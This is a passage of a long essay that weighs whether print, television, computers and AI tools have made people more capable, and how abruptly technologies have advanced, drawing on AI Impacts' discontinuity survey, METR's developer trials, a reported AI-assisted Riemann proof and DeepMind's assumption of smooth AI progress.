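The Riemann proof is harder to classify. At first glance Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the earlier proof, and his Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to distinguish deep new concepts from existing techniques. Later work made the argument easier to read. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that a team at Anthropic working with Claude cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within five days, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the basic argument in 15 steps. His account connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians had studied for other reasons.

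Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao had said he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. From what people have understood so far, the proof looks more like a new connection. A defender could call that reorganization.

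This defence would apply equally to human mathematicians. Every theorem follows from axioms they already accept, so in a loose sense every proof rearranges what people know. Strassen's 1969 discovery used only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If that counts as reorganizing, then models can reorganize and still do the work of great mathematicians, and the word no longer distinguishes storing knowledge from producing it. If it does not count, it is hard to see why the proof that no method can beat 2.25 should.

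The premise therefore holds as a claim about where models get their material, but it is false, at least in mathematics, if it means that their output contains nothing new.

### Why mathematics might be special

The argument about averages still explains what a model is likely to produce in a single attempt, but a proof checker can reject the bad attempts. Suppose a model finds the right next step in a proof only once in a thousand tries. After 5,000 independent tries, the chance that it has found the step at least once is over 99%. The checker can pick out that success, so the system reliably finds a step that the model alone would almost always get wrong in one try.

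Most work has no such checker. The Knight Institute essay discusses governments that use language models to read public comments on proposed rules. The models are good at grouping common opinions but poor at spotting a comment that raises a problem nobody had thought of, and no program can confirm that such a comment matters. According to the essay, officials also use odd cases to refine their understanding of a policy, whereas algorithms apply the old rule to them, perhaps with great confidence.

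Informed people disagree about how far the mathematical results extend. Understanding AI says models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods should work for anything one can definitely test, and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

The proofs weaken the claim about agents less, because neither shows that a model has goals of its own. The scaling claim also concerns larger versions of the designs of 2025, and a model that works with a proof checker is more than a larger model. But the contrast with a card catalogue has become hard to maintain. In August 2026 Anthropic described a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had reached while working on the full problem at a person's request. Claude volunteered to write up the finding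 as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Although a person set the task, Claude took over some of what Engelbart called the executive process, the choice of what to do next.

### A singularity in the past

Some of the same writers also defend the historical comparison by placing the singularity in the past. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) declared that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found that the nineteenth century had every feature science fiction gives to a singularity. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, old limits of distance and time disappeared, and vast systems of information processing appeared in the form of markets and bureaucracies, which operated without regard for people.

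Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, proposed a "Slow Singularity" that has not ended, in which mechanized factories, electricity, computers and AI are successive rounds of one transformation. Each round takes a long time because society has to change, and people fight over which changes to make. The Knight Institute essay calls this process the Long Industrial Revolution and describes AI as another stage of it.

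Shalizi's argument is a useful reminder that people have already lived through changes that made earlier experience a poor guide. But it doesn't count against a sudden arrival of machine intelligence, because Vinge's Singularity requires superhuman intelligence, and Shalizi says that his markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Someone could accept everything he says about the nineteenth century and still expect Vinge's event in the twenty-first. The industrial revolution may even slightly support that expectation, because it shows that the pace of change can rise and stay high.

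Farrell and Shalizi do not claim to have refuted fast timelines. They say they are not trying to predict the future, and that their focus on language models plays down scientific uses of AI such as work on protein folding. Their essay appeared in May, before the proofs. Its account of how AI will affect governments could be right even if its remarks about novelty are wrong for mathematics.

### What print did not do by itself

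The comparison also needs an accurate account of print. Farrell and colleagues say that eighteenth-century advances in printing played an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution by letting new ideas spread quickly. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein had made a larger claim in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), that print gave texts a fixed and standard form and so helped to bring about the Reformation and modern science. Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the press could not do this by itself. Pirated and faulty editions were common, and readers came to trust printed books only because printers, booksellers and learned societies worked to make them trustworthy.

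Farrell and colleagues largely allow for this objection. They call print and the other technologies of the period both causes and effects of social change, and say that science also depended on coffee houses, fast mail, journals and peer review. But the objection still limits the comparison, because if print needed those institutions, we can infer little from the invention of a new cultural technology about when its effects will come or what they will be.

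Print also depended on a steady supply of authors. Farrell and colleagues describe a lasting conflict between distributors of information, who want it cheaply, and its producers, who want to be paid, though each group needs the other. They worry that large models will make the conflict worse. The dispute about originality therefore has practical consequences. A technology that only passes on what people know would eventually suffer if people stopped producing anything new. One that also makes discoveries would suffer less, at least in the fields where it makes them.

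The Riemann proof offers some early evidence on whether institutions will slow AI as they slowed print. Proof-checking programs and the people who run them certified 17 million lines in a day, and Claude helped to shorten the proof. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that by 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz had published a six-page account of the central argument for human readers. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, has moved more slowly. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it has not decided whether to pay, because its rules date from before AI.

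## Studies of whether media and computers made people more capable

Children from homes full of books tend to do well at school, but their parents also tend to be richer and better educated, so the comparison shows little about how much the books helped. Engelbart's account of the past depends on how much the technology itself made people more capable. Researchers can estimate that effect when a lottery or an accident of geography decides who gets a technology first. They have done so for the printing press, television, home computers and AI tools, and the results range from large gains to some losses.

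### Printing presses and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 printers had opened workshops in 205 European cities. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared how much these cities and similar cities without a press later grew. Few records of income survive for individual cities, so Dittmar measured their growth by population. Death rates in the cities of the time exceeded birth rates, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, usually with better wages or more trade.

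Dittmar found that cities with an early press grew by 0.19 log points more than others between 1500 and 1600, after controlling for factors such as size, country, access to water and political status. This means that a city with an early press was, on average, about 21% larger (e^0.19 ≈ 1.21) after a century than an otherwise similar city that started at the same size. Between 1400 and 1500, the same cities had not grown significantly faster than others.

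Printers might still have chosen towns that were about to prosper, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to address this. Casting metal type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret, and no known manual explained the process until 1540. Most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle and carried it outward from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press whatever their prospects. Using distance as an instrumental variable, Dittmar first estimated how it affected a city's chance of having a press, then whether cities with a better chance for that reason grew faster. This gave a much larger effect of 0.58 log points, which would make a city with a press nearly 80% larger.

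The larger figure is very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a city about 1% larger to one more than three times the size. If the figure is right, printing accounted for 68% of all city growth in the sixteenth century, compared with 18% on the simpler estimate. Both shares assume that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of cities without them.

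Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, questions the use of distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press. Presses had reached more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries by 1480, so Zhao sees no reason why distance from Mainz should still have decided who had one in 1500. The two could be correlated anyway, because many things vary gradually across a map and so correlate with distance from almost any point on it. Zhao simulated outcomes that depended entirely on distance from one random place, then ran regressions to explain them by distance from another place that had no influence. The irrelevant distance was statistically significant 94% of the time.

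Dittmar had tried something similar with real cities. Replacing distance from Mainz with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg gave no significant effect of printing, which is some reassurance. Another check is less reassuring than it looks. Dittmar found no significant relationship between distance from Mainz and city growth in the century before printing spread, but the estimate for that century (−0.05) is larger than the one for the century after (−0.03), and it misses significance only because it is much less precise. Cities near Mainz may already have been growing faster, although an earlier version of the analysis, with different controls, suggested the opposite. The 21% therefore describes what happened more reliably than the 80% measures what printing caused.

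Most of the advantage came from sea ports. Among cities with population records for every century from 1300 to 1800, ports with presses grew by 1.39 log points more in the sixteenth century than ports without them, which is a factor of four. Only 16 ports in this sample had presses, though. Away from the sea, the advantage was 0.10 log points, too small to distinguish from zero. Dittmar attributes the ports' advantage to printed textbooks of commercial arithmetic that taught students to convert currencies and calculate interest and shares of profit. These skills were most valuable where merchants traded over long distances.

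If that is right, it is a good example of augmentation, since a merchant with a printed manual still runs the business. But nobody tested the merchants' abilities, and the size of a city is only an indirect measure of what its inhabitants could work out. Economists have also found no effect of the press in data on overall productivity or income per person.

### Television before school

The US government stopped issuing television licences from September 1948 to April 1952 because stations in neighbouring areas were interfering with one another. As a result, some cities had television years before others. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) used the delay to estimate how early viewing affected children. The test scores came from a 1965 survey of American schools and covered more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12.

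Suppose a city got its first television station in 1954. Its twelfth-graders of 1965, born around 1948, had no local television before they started school, while its sixth-graders, born around 1954, had it all their lives. In a city with a station since 1948, both groups had it from early childhood. If early television helped, sixth-graders should do better relative to twelfth-graders in the 1954 city than in the 1948 city. Comparing children within each city removes the effect of permanent differences between the cities.

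Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that an extra year of television before school raised test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. On an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that would be about a third of a point. They could rule out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year, but not the possibility that television had no effect.

The gains were largest for children whose families spoke another language at home and for those whose mothers had not finished high school. Gentzkow and Shapiro concluded that the effect depends on what television replaces. They cite a 1959 comparison of two Canadian towns, only one of which had television. First-graders in that town watched for about 100 minutes a day and gave up roughly 35 minutes of radio, 33 of play, 20 of reading and films, and 13 of sleep. Television was probably a bad substitute for reading with a parent. Gentzkow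 and Shapiro's estimates cover only preschool viewing in the 1950s and effects that lasted into adolescence.

Most of what those children watched was entertainment, but the makers of Sesame Street, an American programme first shown in November 1969, set out to prepare poorer children for school. Many stations carried it on ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels, whose signals did not travel as far as ordinary ones. Only 54% of homes with a television had a set that could receive UHF, so about a third of Americans lived where they could not get the programme. *Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019) compares children young enough to benefit with slightly older ones, in counties with good and bad reception.

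In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney estimated that good television reception reduced a child's chance of falling behind the normal grade for their age by 16%. The estimate is based on who could receive the programme, because nobody recorded which children watched it. A child's grade is also a crude measure of ability, and the estimates for later education and earnings were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

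The Educational Testing Service had already run a randomized trial in which it gave some low-income families in Los Angeles converters for UHF signals and some in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, cable television. Children in these families improved on a vocabulary test by 0.36 standard deviations relative to the rest, a very large effect by the standards of this subject. But according to Kearney and Levine, children with the equipment gained 1.7 points over the year and the others lost 3.7, so about two-thirds of the difference came from the decline in the comparison group. The researchers had also urged the families with the equipment to watch, and the extra attention to learning may itself have affected the scores.

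### Home computers and school laptops

Fairlie and Robinson (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren*, ran a randomized trial rather than relying on a natural experiment. They recruited 1,123 pupils in 15 California schools who had no computer at home and randomly chose 559 to receive refurbished machines in the autumn. The others received theirs at the end of the school year. The computers had no effect on grades, test scores, attendance or discipline, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects in either direction. Pupils given a computer used computers more for schoolwork, but also more for games and social networking.

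The trial lasted less than a year, and pupils got no training. It also included only families that had not bought a computer themselves, and these families may have had less use for one. In an earlier study of Romanian families, Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches compared those who just qualified for a computer voucher with those who just missed it. Children in the families that qualified got lower grades but did better on tests of cognitive and computer skills, so a single measure of capability would have missed either the loss or the gain. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials of social programmes, attributes the lower grades to children using the computers mostly for games and seldom for homework.

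Teachers and pupils may need more than a year to learn what a computer is good for. Engelbart thought a writer would need a long time to exhaust the possibilities of even a simple copying machine. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) tested for longer-term effects with ten years of data from 531 rural primary schools in Peru. The government had chosen some of these schools at random to receive a laptop for every pupil. The researchers found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing secondary school or going to university. In a later summary, Cueto and colleagues wrote that they could rule out gains in second-grade exam scores above 0.05 standard deviations, which is less than one IQ point.

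The pupils got better at using the laptops but not at tests of vocabulary, working memory or abstract reasoning, and the laptops hardly improved their skills on other computers. The government began giving some laptops to the comparison schools in 2011, which made the comparison less sharp, but the results were the same for the early years, when the difference in access was larger. A more serious limitation is that teachers made little use of the laptops in class, even though many had attended training. The trial is therefore strong evidence that handing out laptops achieves little, but much weaker evidence about what a class could do with laptops and a teacher who knew how to use them. Cueto and colleagues observe that where technology has helped pupils in developing countries, it has often come with guided learning and extra teaching time.

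### Search engines and memory

Search engines reduce the need to remember things, and psychologists have tested whether people remember less as a result. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who believed the computer would erase the trivia recalled more of it afterwards than those who believed the computer would save it. When the computer saved the statements in folders, people recalled where to find them better than the statements themselves. In another experiment, people who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, supposedly because they were already thinking of looking up the answers.

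Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples, and the colour-naming experiment was one of the eight that failed to replicate. They did not repeat the experiment on saving and erasing, but later work supports it. In 2021 Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remember saved information less well, provided that they have reason to trust the saving process.

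That condition makes the effect look more like a sensible division of labour than damage. A person who trusts the computer is like Otto with his notebook, and has lost nothing as long as the computer works. But these experiments took minutes and used trivia, so they cannot show whether years of searching leave people remembering too little to ask good questions, which is the more worrying possibility.

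### The rise and fall of IQ scores

Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, often by about three points a decade, but this is weak evidence that the media spreading over the same period made people more capable. Schooling, nutrition, health and family size were also changing, and a national average has no comparison group without radio or television. Scores were already rising before television existed, and the largest gains were on abstract puzzles, although books and broadcasts would more obviously improve vocabulary and general knowledge. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that conscripts' scores peaked among men born in the mid-1970s and then declined. The same decline appears between older and younger brothers, so a change in which families had children cannot be the only cause. Something in the environment must have changed, but the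 decline is also weak evidence that computers were responsible.

### Software developers with and without AI

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI was saving them time, and on average they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

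METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new recruits. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (range −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the recruits (−15% to +9%). Both ranges include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have saved no time.

The true time saving was probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to take part. Some refused to do half their work without it, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take five hours without AI and four and a half with it, and two that each take twenty hours without AI and two with it. AI would cut the total by half, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer kept the two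 long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving would be 10%.

Hours had also become harder to record, since some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much. Neither trial covers the tools of late 2026.

Surveys don't require persuading people to work without AI, but they depend on people knowing what they would have done without it. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. Speed and value can differ because people start using AI for tasks that were not worth the time before. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive chart that would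 once have taken two days, but gain little from it.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged themselves in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. The survey is good evidence that technical workers feel much more productive, but it does not establish that their output has doubled, and METR does not claim that it does.

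### What counts as augmented intelligence

"Augmented human intelligence" can mean that people produce more with a tool, that they have access to more knowledge, or that they are more capable even after the tool is gone. The studies measured different things, so only some of them bear on each meaning.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dittmar | Growth of cities with presses | More output, very indirectly |
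| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Test scores years after preschool viewing | Ability without the tool |
| Kearney and Levine | Whether pupils were in the normal grade for their age | Ability without the tool, roughly |
| Fairlie and Robinson | School grades and test scores | Mostly ability without the tool |
| Cueto and colleagues | Exams, cognitive tests and computer skills | Ability without the tool, and skill in using it |
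| Sparrow, Liu and Wegner | Memory for facts and for where to find them | Ability without the tool, and knowledge within reach |
| METR, trials | Time to finish software tasks | More output |
| METR, survey | Workers' own estimates of speed and value | More output, as workers perceive it |

Engelbart claimed only that people and their tools together could solve harder problems. An exam taken without laptops is a stricter test than his claim requires, so the results from California and Peru do not refute it. METR's first trial counts more strongly against his claim, because it compared people doing their normal work with and without the tool and found them slower with it. The second trial suggests that this changed within about a year.

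Print and search engines probably made people more capable mainly by putting knowledge within reach, but this meaning of "more capable" has the least direct evidence. To test it, a researcher would have to give people an unfamiliar problem and see whether they could find the information they needed and use it correctly. The merchants in Dittmar's study may have done this with their manuals, but the population figures are not enough to confirm it.

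The different meanings can also conflict. Suppose a developer finishes a job in eight hours with AI and ten without it. In a trial like METR's, this would count as a 20% time saving. But if the developer could have done the job in eight hours before using AI, the tool has only made up for a skill that has faded. METR did not measure how fast its participants were before they adopted AI, and their reluctance to work without it could reflect either a large benefit or a lost habit of working unaided. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

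## How abruptly printing and other technologies advanced

Printers spread across Europe within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press. That sounds abrupt, but scribes had been producing more and more books for centuries, and a fair measure has to allow for the growth already under way. The measure of discontinuity that AI Impacts (2019) uses does so by counting in years of progress at the old rate. To find that rate, the group's researchers collect the best figure they can find for each date, judge whether growth so far looks linear or exponential, and take the average rate between the first and last points of the trend. For a quantity that has been doubling every T years:

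discontinuity = T × log₂(new level ÷ old level) − years since the last reading

If book output doubles every 104 years, a sudden fourfold rise is two doublings, or about 208 years of progress at once. If the last measurement was a century earlier, the old trend accounts for 100 of those years, so the discontinuity is 108 years. By the same subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden return to the old trend doesn't count as a discontinuity.

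A large number can mean little when the record is short or erratic. The researchers therefore also judge by eye whether each jump clearly departs from an established trend, and call those that do "robust".

### Books before and after the press

The historians Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth, and found average growth of about 1% a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020) divides these estimates into two exponential trends. Output doubled every 104 years up to 1500 (about 0.7% growth a year) and every 43 years afterwards (about 1.6%). Over three centuries, the earlier rate would multiply output by about seven and the later rate by more than a hundred.

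So the rate of growth changed, but it is less clear that the press caused a jump. Each point in the series is the number of books produced in the previous hundred years. AI Impacts calculates jumps of 180 years at 1500 and 138 years at 1550, both after the press, which it dates to about 1439. (Its summary mistakenly gives 1492.) But it also calculates jumps of 161 years at 900, 134 at 1200 and 23 at 1300, long before Gutenberg.

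The jump at 900 can be recalculated from the manuscript counts reproduced in the online encyclopedia Vikidia. Western Europe produced an estimated 13,552 manuscripts in the sixth century and 43,702 in the eighth, which implies that output doubled about every 118 years. In the ninth century it produced 201,742, or 2.2 doublings in a hundred years. That growth would have taken about 261 years at the earlier rate, so the figure for 900 is about 161 years ahead of the earlier trend. Output then fell by a third in the tenth century, so extrapolating from the figure for 900 would have given a badly wrong forecast.

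New copying methods probably explain little of these early surges. According to Buringh and Van Zanden, the numbers of monasteries and universities and the growth of towns account for almost 60% of the variation in medieval output per person. The series therefore mostly tracks demand for books. AI Impacts would have preferred a measure such as pages per worker per hour but found no such data. That measure would show whether the press stood out from earlier improvements in hand copying.

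The points are also too far apart to show whether the press caused a jump at the scale of years, though it may have caused one at the scale of centuries. The jump at 1500 implies that Europe produced more than six times as many books in the fifteenth century as in the fourteenth. If a yearly series had gained those extra 180 years of progress evenly over the second half of the fifteenth century, each reading would have been less than four years ahead of the old trend, well under the ten-year threshold.

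The method of counting also changes with the press. Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* explains that the early estimates count individual manuscripts, while the later ones count titles and editions. Buringh and Van Zanden corrected the manuscript figures for places and periods with poor coverage. For printed books, they multiplied the number of titles by an assumed print run, which rose from about 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500. They deliberately chose low figures, so the true rise may have been larger, but some of the apparent jump could come from combining two kinds of estimate.

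### The price of a copy

Prices should reflect the effect of the press more directly, because labour was the main cost of a book. Our World in Data cites an estimate that a copyist could write 3,000 words of plain text a day, so a Bible would take 136 days. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins per section to set and print a translation of Plato's dialogues, while a scribe might have charged one florin per section. The press made 1,025 copies and the scribe would have made one, so the cost per copy fell by a factor of about 341. The saving depended on the long print run, because a single copy would have cost three times as much from the press as from the scribe.

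Broader records show smaller changes. One measure of productivity in English book-making, a craftsman's wage divided by the price of a standard book, rose twentyfold in the first two centuries of printing, doubling about every 46 years. Dutch book prices fell by about four-fifths between the early 1470s and 1485. That fall is abrupt, but the Dutch record begins too late to show how prices were changing before the press.

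The English price record goes back further, but the economic historian Gregory Clark found only 32 quotations from before 1450, for manuscripts that varied in size and quality. His series shows two large falls in price, one around 1350, when paper may have been replacing parchment, and one after the press. The press looks like a discontinuity if the trend starts after paper arrived, but if it starts earlier, printed books could be part of one long decline. AI Impacts considers the data too poor to decide between these readings.

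### Ten jumps of more than a century

Books are one of 21 cases in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020 to cover 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a hundred years. Twelve trends (32%) had a robust jump of at least a hundred years, and ten events caused all of these robust jumps.

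| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
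| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
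| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

A large jump need not matter much to anyone. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and that the Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit something the size of a city. Important inventions can also arrive without a clear jump. Penicillin produced no clear jump in progress against American syphilis deaths, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced at most a moderate one, though the data are doubtful.

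Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts found no jump of a hundred years in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. Six is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because one determined builder can go far beyond everyone else on a feature that few people have tried to maximize.

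Some of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The first aeroplane flew at up to about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners a few years later. Aeroplanes then got faster every year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected sixteen years of improvement in speed all at once. With missiles, a jump was unavoidable, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, far faster than any aeroplane. Grace observes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

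Jumps also tended to come with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year from then on. Grace compared the jumps and rate changes quickly and recommends checking the result before relying on it. If it holds, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow.

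### The Atlantic telegraph

In the early 1850s the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* compares how fast ships and telegraph cables could carry 140 characters, or about 25 words. Besides the jumps for two telegraph cables, it lists a jump of 1,465 years for Columbus's second voyage in 1493, but the only earlier voyage in the data is his first. It leaves out the years from 1493 to 1841 because the records are too incomplete.

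The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 barely worked. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer raised the voltage, which destroyed the insulation, and the cable failed within six weeks.

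Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster than the cable for messages longer than about 1,400 words at the speed of the queen's message, or about 3,400 words at the speed of Buchanan's reply. The cable therefore put a short telegram 2,085 years ahead of the trend but did not speed up a long report. The size of the jump depends on the message length, and AI Impacts chose 140 characters somewhat arbitrarily.

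The choice of route also affects how abrupt the progress looks. The telegraph spread from shorter routes to longer ones, but across the Atlantic it went from useless to far better than a ship in one step. A record of Atlantic crossings leaves out the electric telegraphs already working on land and the chains of semaphore towers that passed signals before them. AI Impacts expected such a narrow measure to make jumps more likely.

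The second working cable came eight years after the first, mostly because few people would support another attempt. The *Great Eastern* laid it in 1866, a year after a cable had broken with more than a thousand miles on the seabed. The American businessman Cyrus Field led all the attempts and put in much of his own money, and Grace thinks his persistence might have brought fast transatlantic messages years earlier. His persistence would hardly have changed the size of either jump, so one person can affect when an abrupt advance happens without much affecting how abrupt it is.

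AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a different measure of communication, multiplying the information a system carries each second by the distance it carries it. This product rose from 1840 to 2015, a period that includes both telegraph cables, without a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. That result assumes a curve on which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. On an ordinary exponential curve, optical fibre would be a 27-year jump, although AI Impacts suspects that it lacked data on better copper cables and worse fibres. It warned in 2023 that the analysis contains uncorrected errors, which it thinks are unlikely to affect the conclusion.

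Transatlantic cable capacity also grew without a jump from 1956 to 2018. It grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, during the boom in internet companies, then stagnated for 15 years.

The survey contains little about broadcasting. AI Impacts thinks radio was probably not a discontinuity in message speed, and it has no data series for television. For computing, it examined the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, which were never ten years ahead of the trend. It also examined AlexNet, the program that won a 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, but the contest had begun two years earlier, so there was little earlier data to establish one.

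### The argument for smooth progress in AI

Google DeepMind bases part of its safety planning on this record. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If so, the company can test its safeguards on each new system and prepare for the next few steps, without yet having to guard against arbitrarily powerful systems. The plan can still work if some improvements are sudden, so long as they are not too large, frequent or general.

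Their argument starts with how researchers divide a problem into parts when a great many people want it solved. If the result depends on every part, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. In a job with ten equal stages, for example, making one stage instantaneous saves only a tenth of the time. If the parts can substitute for one another, progress is the sum of many contributions, so a jump in one makes less difference to the total. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first, which leaves fewer large ones for later.

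This reasoning should apply to any quantity that people work hard to improve, so Shah and colleagues check it against the AI Impacts survey and conclude that large jumps are rare. The six trends with no hundred-year jump support their argument, because those trends measured what people wanted most from the product. But Grace listed the effect of research effort as a question the survey had not yet answered.

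They cite AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* for the low base rate. It calls the rate "extremely low", based on about five verified examples from a then unfinished investigation. After the full survey, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

In the survey, each trend had on average a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump, which would give a single AI trend a chance of about 2% over twenty years. But these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in a trend. Progress was slow in most of the years surveyed, so a field that progresses quickly could have a much higher yearly chance of a jump. One piece of evidence against this is that seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps, including jumps of less than a century of progress, happened by 1960, although technology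 continued to improve quickly afterwards.

Even if Shah and colleagues are right, AI need not arrive gradually. They say that once AI systems do machine-learning research as well as experts, there is a significant chance of a large jump relative to calendar time. Research effort would soar too, so abilities could stay on trend relative to effort. AI Impacts measured jumps against time rather than effort, which makes its survey an imperfect test. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Part of the jump in 1945 may therefore reflect a jump in spending, which approximate continuity allows.

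### How far the survey applies to AI

The same event can look large or small depending on the curve that researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was linear or exponential. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had grown along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Apparently nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, so the hyperbola was a poor guide to what came next. Anyone who measures AI progress also has to choose which curve to extend, usually with a much shorter record.

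AI Impacts looked for abrupt cases by asking people online and searching for images of steep graphs, and collected about ninety suggestions. Discover reported that AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. Seeking out abrupt cases should make jumps look more common than they are, which strengthens the case for continuity, so AI Impacts treats its 32% as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It could still have missed jumps in trends that it studied only for short periods.

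*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey with similar results, classifies 12 of 50 technologies (24%) as having had a "big" discontinuity. Its author supposes that a third of these might count as large and robust on closer study, which would leave 8%. That figure is the chance over a technology's whole history, not per year.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI may differ from technologies such as bridges and ships. AI Impacts reviews several arguments for this. One is that humans achieve far more than other apes although the two separated recently in evolution, so a small change in a mind might produce a large change in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things people now do well, and that human success may come more from sharing ideas through language than from individual brilliance. Another argument is that intelligence might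 depend on one simple idea that someone could discover in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple ideas, yet jumps in technology have been rare.

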